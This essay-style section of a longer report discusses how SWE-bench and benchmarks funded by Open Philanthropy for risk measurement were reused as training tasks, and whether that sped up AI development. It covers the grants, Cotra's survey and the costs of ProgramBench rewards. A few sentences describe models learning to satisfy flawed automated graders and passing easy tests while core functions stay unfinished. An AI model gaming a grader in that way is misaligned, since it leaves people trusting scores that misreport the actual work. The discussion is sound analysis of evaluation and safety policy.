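Practice with the format is hard to separate from ability because models acquire ability partly through practice. Song and colleagues' training on repository tasks raised an old Qwen model's score on Verified about tenfold. SWE-MILE's training and Meta's self-play also raised scores on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. But Pro has the same format, so these results don't show whether the models also became better at understanding vague requests or writing code that maintainers would accept.

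Scaffolds can affect scores as much as training does, at least for weak models. In the SWE-Gym experiments, the largest Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose more from changing the scaffold than from training. Epoch AI's re-run shows that scaffolds still had a significant effect on the strongest models' scores in 2026, but it changed the environments and token limits at the same time as the scaffold.

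No published study separates all four causes for a leading model. Researchers could do this by training two copies of the same model, one with repository tasks and one without, and keeping the benchmark's fixes out of both training sets. They could then run both copies in several scaffolds, on familiar and unfamiliar projects, and have maintainers review the patches. A third copy, trained on both the repository tasks and the fixes, would show how much memorizing the fixes raises scores. The leading developers have the models and computing power for this comparison but do not appear to have published one.

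## Funding benchmarks to measure AI, and the charge that this speeds it up

Some work on SWE-bench and similar tests came from people who wanted to know how dangerous AI was becoming. OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified for its own risk assessments, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy offered millions of dollars for new benchmarks of AI agents. Critics objected that such tests also help developers build more capable agents. Developers did go on to train models on tasks in SWE-bench's format, but it is unclear how much later they would have done something similar without the benchmark.

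### OpenAI's safety reasons for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. One of the framework's risk categories was model autonomy, or how much a model can do without human help. A model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key part of the Medium risk level in that category.

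OpenAI worried mainly that impossible tasks in a test make a model look less capable than it is, so a developer that relies on the test may take too few precautions. OpenAI also pointed out how much a score depends on the scaffold. GPT-4 resolved 2.7 percent of SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a later one, CodeR. Because outsiders can build better scaffolds after a model's release, OpenAI argued that risk assessments should allow for such improvements and that developers should keep repeating the tests.

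SWE-bench was one of several tests that OpenAI used for the Medium level. The company warned that the benchmark covered a narrow part of that level and that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. On 10 November 2023, Ajeya Cotra announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that the organization would fund benchmarks that test AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks could not resolve this disagreement, because most tested answers to self-contained questions.

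It wanted early warning of three developments in particular: agents that could replace people in large professions, cause destruction on a large scale, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. The request set out three priorities, which it called the three Cs:

- Construct validity means that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions to games, because people disagree about what a high score in a game implies.
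- Consequential tasks are ones whose solution would clearly matter. The hardest should take an expert at least a few hours. An extreme example, which the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had proposed, was to have an AI system make a million dollars.
- A continuous scale lets scores rise gradually as models improve. Open Philanthropy suggested partial credit and a range of tasks from easy to very hard.

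In return, it would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs, or had only ten or twenty tasks. Grants would usually be between $300,000 and $3 million. Applicants had to test at least one existing agent on their benchmark, but projects that mainly aimed to build better agents were ineligible. The request closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants.

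The properties Open Philanthropy was willing to give up are largely the ones that made SWE-bench useful for training. A benchmark with twenty tasks, each costing thousands of dollars and needing a human judge, would be a poor source of rewards for a model that needs 100,000 attempts. SWE-bench has thousands of tasks that are cheap to grade and scored objectively. It is weaker on the three Cs, because it gives no partial credit and OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 77.8 percent of its tasks would take an engineer less than an hour.

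However, the three Cs do not prevent a benchmark from being used in training. Partial credit helps a model learn from tasks it cannot yet finish. And if a benchmark measures a valuable skill accurately, practising on similar tasks is likely to teach that skill.

### Cotra's argument about acceleration

Cotra addressed the risk of acceleration on the day of the announcement, in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (an RFP is a request for proposals). In an email to the people surveyed, Cotra wrote, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". Better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers design and train better models. Cotra considered acceleration harmful, other things being equal, because the world was not ready for very powerful AI.

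Cotra judged that two expected benefits outweighed the harm. Good benchmarks could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was. They would also make it possible to require developers to take specific precautions once their models reached certain measured abilities.

Cotra ran the survey to guard against the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each decide alone to do something risky, the most optimistic of them may go ahead even if most of the others think it harmful. She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the request, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Many found the question difficult, and 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn.

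Non-response would not change the overall result, because even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53 percent, would have been in favour. The choice of people is a more serious weakness. A commenter on the post thought an independent party should have run the survey, because it was not anonymous and Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field.

In one of the published answers, Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought it depended on how much work on more capable agents the money would pay for or encourage. Habryka would have opposed a $5 million training run in game environments, but expected runs under about $1 million to be fine. This treats the cost of training as a guide to the harm, but a project's cost can be a poor guide to its effects. SWE-smith's training tasks cost about $1,360 to make, and other groups then used its methods in much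 larger projects.

Nate Soares had no idea whether the request was good or bad, but he questioned its benefits. He feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed dangerous abilities. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* (2025), British and American government institutes did use benchmarks that the request had funded, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Cotra had hoped for this kind of use, but it does not show that the results changed anyone's decision.

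In the slides for its webinar on the request, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, Open Philanthropy also suggested reducing the risk in some cases by not releasing a benchmark. Withholding SWE-bench would have done little unless the researchers had also kept their method secret, because the builders of the training gyms copied the method rather than the test tasks.

### Where the money went

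Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton in May 2024. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. The money was for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, one of SWE-bench's authors, to benchmark agents in software engineering. It did not pay for the creation of SWE-bench, which had appeared seven months earlier, a month before the request.

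Open Philanthropy also recommended a gift of $739,866 to Koushik Sen's team at the University of California, Berkeley, for a software engineering benchmark built with the team's Repository2Environment (R2E) framework. R2E turns code repositories into environments where programs can run. A third award, of $547,452, went to Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work.

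Each award has some connection to one of the early training sets:

| Award for measurement | Amount | Connection to a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | Four of SWE-smith's ten authors were at Princeton, and the paper thanks Open Philanthropy for funding |
| Berkeley, Sen | $739,866 | Sen co-wrote *R2E-Gym*, which acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant for R2E |
| Carnegie Mellon, Neubig | $547,452 | Neubig co-wrote the SWE-Gym paper |

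The evidence is strongest for Berkeley. *R2E-Gym* acknowledges support from "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant". It gives no amount, but the framework, the professor and the funder all match those of the $739,866 gift, so this is very probably the same money. If so, money intended for a benchmark helped support a training set, though the share is unknown. Some of the authors also had support from the US National Science Foundation and from companies that sponsor their laboratory. Together AI later trained DeepSWE on R2E-Gym's tasks.

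The link to SWE-smith is weaker. SWE-smith acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz but does not name a grant. Narasimhan is not an author, although the paper thanks him for discussions. The Princeton grant may have paid for part of SWE-smith, or the acknowledgement may refer to other money. A shared author is not evidence that the Carnegie Mellon award paid for any of SWE-Gym.

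These teams were open about what the training sets were for. Yang and colleagues wanted to help open-source researchers build stronger agents, because the best ones depended on companies' private models. A proposal with that main aim would have been ineligible under the 2023 request. But a team that can build hundreds of runnable environments for a benchmark can use the same tools to build thousands for training, so restricting the purpose of proposals gives a funder limited control over how the tools are later used.

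### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The grants drew public criticism before any of these training sets existed. On 12 July 2024, the Effective Altruism Forum user defun (2024) pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of them had gone to professors developing agents. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience and human knowledge. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent. OpenDevin later became OpenHands, the scaffold in which Pan and colleagues trained their models.

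The post also quoted an Open Philanthropy employee, who said in the webinar that applicants would need to put some effort into a capable agent to show what existing models could do. The employee expected most of the work to go into measurement.

The commenter who replied in most detail defended funding people who do both helpful and harmful work, as long as the money goes to the helpful part. Benchmarks suit this because a funder can easily see whether the researchers did a good job. The commenter agreed that a benchmark might speed up research by giving people something to aim at, and thought this would matter more as AI came closer to having major effects. But developers already had other benchmarks to aim at, so one more would speed up research only a little, and it might greatly improve public understanding. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grants, because most projects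 of this kind disappoint.

One person thought $1.5 million was probably too much if it brought one more person into AI safety research within a year, but almost certainly worthwhile if it brought ten. Another asked for more transparency about whether the money directly funded OpenDevin.

Both sides saw benchmarks mainly as targets and worried about who was getting the money. Neither considered that other researchers might copy a benchmark's construction to make training tasks, as Pan and colleagues did five months later. This weakens the argument that an extra benchmark adds little, because developers who already have good targets may not need another but can still use a new method for producing graded tasks.

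### Whether end-to-end tasks resist training

A funder might hope to limit acceleration by paying only for end-to-end tests, in which a model does a whole job, rather than tests of component skills such as writing one function or finding the right file. End-to-end tests should be harder to learn from than short exercises, which give quick feedback on a single skill. A whole job can take hours and end in one score that does not show which step went wrong.

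This was true at first. The models of 2023 solved too few repository tasks to learn efficiently from them, which may partly explain why 14 months passed between SWE-bench and SWE-Gym.

But the difficulty did not last, because models improved and researchers found ways around the remaining problems. For example, Cui and colleagues gave credit for intermediate steps, which in effect split one long task back into component skills without requiring a separate test for each.

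"End-to-end" is also a relative term. In 2023, SWE-bench was the realistic alternative to single-function coding exercises. By May 2026, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) was describing repairing a single bug as a focused and limited task, although several people on its team had worked on SWE-bench or SWE-smith. A test that is too long for today's models to learn from may work well for training the next generation.

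Three other properties better explain why SWE-bench became training material: a program can grade the result, a container can return each task to its starting state, and GitHub has millions more pull requests that could be made into similar tasks. Two later benchmarks of whole jobs differ sharply on these points.

| | SWE-bench | GDPval | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what grades the work | The project's own tests | Human reviewers, with an automated grader also available | Tests written by an AI agent |
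| Starting again | Reset a container | Use a fresh copy of the task | Reset a container |
| Source of more tasks | Past pull requests | Experienced professionals | Open-source programs that compile |

### GDPval and human grading

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Human reviewers grade the results, which is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, where every step involves hundreds of attempts. Writing new tasks also requires more professionals, because no public archive contains millions of finished assignments with a reliable way to check each one.

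This makes GDPval harder to copy for training than SWE-bench, but OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and an automated grading service. Any automated score can serve as a reward, even if it is less accurate than a person's. A model trained this way would learn to satisfy the grader even where the grader is wrong, so people would still need to check the result.

Scores also rose even though the benchmark was hard to train on. Patwardhan and colleagues found that leading models' results had improved roughly linearly over time and that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. A benchmark can therefore track progress without being an easy source of training tasks. However, the rise in scores does not show whether models improved through general training or through practice on private tasks of the same kind.

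### ProgramBench and its use as training material

ProgramBench comes closer to what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023 than SWE-bench did, at least in the size of its tasks. A model receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The model has up to six hours and can use any programming language, but it has no internet access.

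An AI agent writes the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it does. A typical task has 770 tests. They check only behaviour, so they cannot share SWE-bench's common fault of requiring a particular function name. If the program's correct behaviour in some case is unclear, the model being tested can try that case on the original.

When Yang and colleagues tested nine models on ProgramBench, none fully solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the tasks. If models' failures made whole jobs hard to train on, ProgramBench would be an excellent example.

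Yet the paper points out that the same method can produce training data. It needs only a project that compiles into a program, without existing tests or a reported bug. No model solved a task, but the large number of tests makes partial credit possible. Suppose four attempts at one task pass 40, 50, 50 and 60 percent of the tests. If only complete success is rewarded, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.071. Dividing each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model can learn from the difference between the best and worst attempts.

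Others soon took up the idea. Harbor's *bencalvert04/programbench*, a user's adaptation of the benchmark for another testing system, uses the share of tests passed as its reward. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, promotes the format in *ProgramBench Vetted* as valuable for reinforcement learning because its many tests provide "dense, behavior-driven reward". Vetto held back 50 tasks for evaluation and says that up to 15 agents, running on five leading models, independently write tests for each program. The company has an interest in the format's success, and its page does not show that training on such tasks works. Cui and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They improved a model's ability to write whole repositories by rewarding each additional test that passed.

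Partial credit on ProgramBench is an imperfect reward. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of the program that works, and that one failed test can mean a fundamental flaw. A model might pass easy tests of help and error messages while leaving the program's main function unfinished. Vetto says it removes repeated tests and looks for such shortcuts.

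Cost is a more lasting obstacle. An attempt cost $3.81 on average with Claude Opus 4.7 and $27.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing Opus once on all 200 tasks therefore costs about $760. A training run as long as DeepSWE's, with roughly 100,000 attempts, would cost about $380,000 at Opus's average and $2.7 million at Sonnet's. A developer pays less than the public price to run its own model, but training on these long tasks would still cost about 500 times as much as testing on them once. That could deter a university group, but probably not a company with a large training budget.

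The changes that make ProgramBench a fairer test also make it a better reward. Similarly, in SWE-Gym, replacing tasks that had unfair tests improved the trained model. Paying to remove errors from a public, automatically graded benchmark therefore also improves a potential training tool. Coefficient Giving partly recognised this problem in its 2025 request for benchmarks. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general coding skill, and wanted researchers to keep representative private test sets unpublished. It also asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into "optimization targets". But the features it listed as desirable included fine-grained scores and feedback from automatic graders, both of which are useful for training.

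### Whether it would have happened anyway

Even without SWE-bench, developers had strong reasons to train models on code. Companies were already selling coding assistants, and a model that could fix bugs by itself was an obvious next product. Researchers also had large collections of programming problems that a computer could grade. *R2E-Gym* lists one from 2021, APPS, which has 10,000 exercises with tests. These exercises do not require navigating a large project, but they had already established the idea of scoring code by running it.

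The materials for repository tasks were public too. GitHub contained the code, the issues, the fixes and the maintainers' tests. SWE-bench turned these into runnable tasks in about eleven weeks. A well-funded company with the same idea could probably have done this within a few months, so SWE-bench directly saved the leading developers little labour.

SWE-bench helped university groups and smaller companies more than it helped the leading American companies. The smaller groups could reuse its scripts, and its tests gave them a common way to show that their training worked. The benchmark may therefore have done more to help open models catch up than to advance the strongest ones. The leading American companies disclose too little about their training for anyone to test this.

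SWE-bench may also have influenced what developers worked on. Once companies advertised their scores, each had a reason to improve at repairing Python projects, even if it would otherwise have started with another programming language or kind of work. This shift would not necessarily have sped up AI progress overall, because it took computing power and researchers from other work. But coding ability may matter more than most skills, since developers use AI to write the software for AI research.

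Developers would therefore very likely have trained on real software tasks without SWE-bench, though some plausibly started months earlier because of it. It seems less likely that the leading companies would have started a year or more later without it, given how ordinary the ingredients were. The 2024 grants probably had an even smaller effect, because SWE-bench and its first training data were already public.

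Internal records could test these guesses. If a company was planning before October 2023 to use pull-request tests as rewards, SWE-bench probably changed little there. If the company's first plans cite SWE-bench and reuse the benchmark's code, the case for an effect is stronger, although the company might soon have had the idea without it.

Researchers could also compare programming languages, since the original SWE-bench contains only Python projects. If the benchmark steered training, models should have improved faster at repairing Python than at repairing Java or C++ after 2023, and the difference should have shrunk once versions for other languages appeared. Models were probably already better at Python because so much public code uses it, so researchers would have to look for a change in the trend, on tasks of similar difficulty.

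A training experiment could measure how well other data would have substituted for SWE-bench. Researchers would train copies of one model with equal compute, one on SWE-bench-style tasks and the others on data available in 2023, such as APPS exercises or human patches without tests. Maintainers would then judge all the models' work on projects unfamiliar to the models. If the substitutes produced most of the improvement, developers would have lost little without SWE-bench. A large gap would show that SWE-bench's format was valuable, but estimating how much time it saved would still require evidence of when someone else would have invented it.
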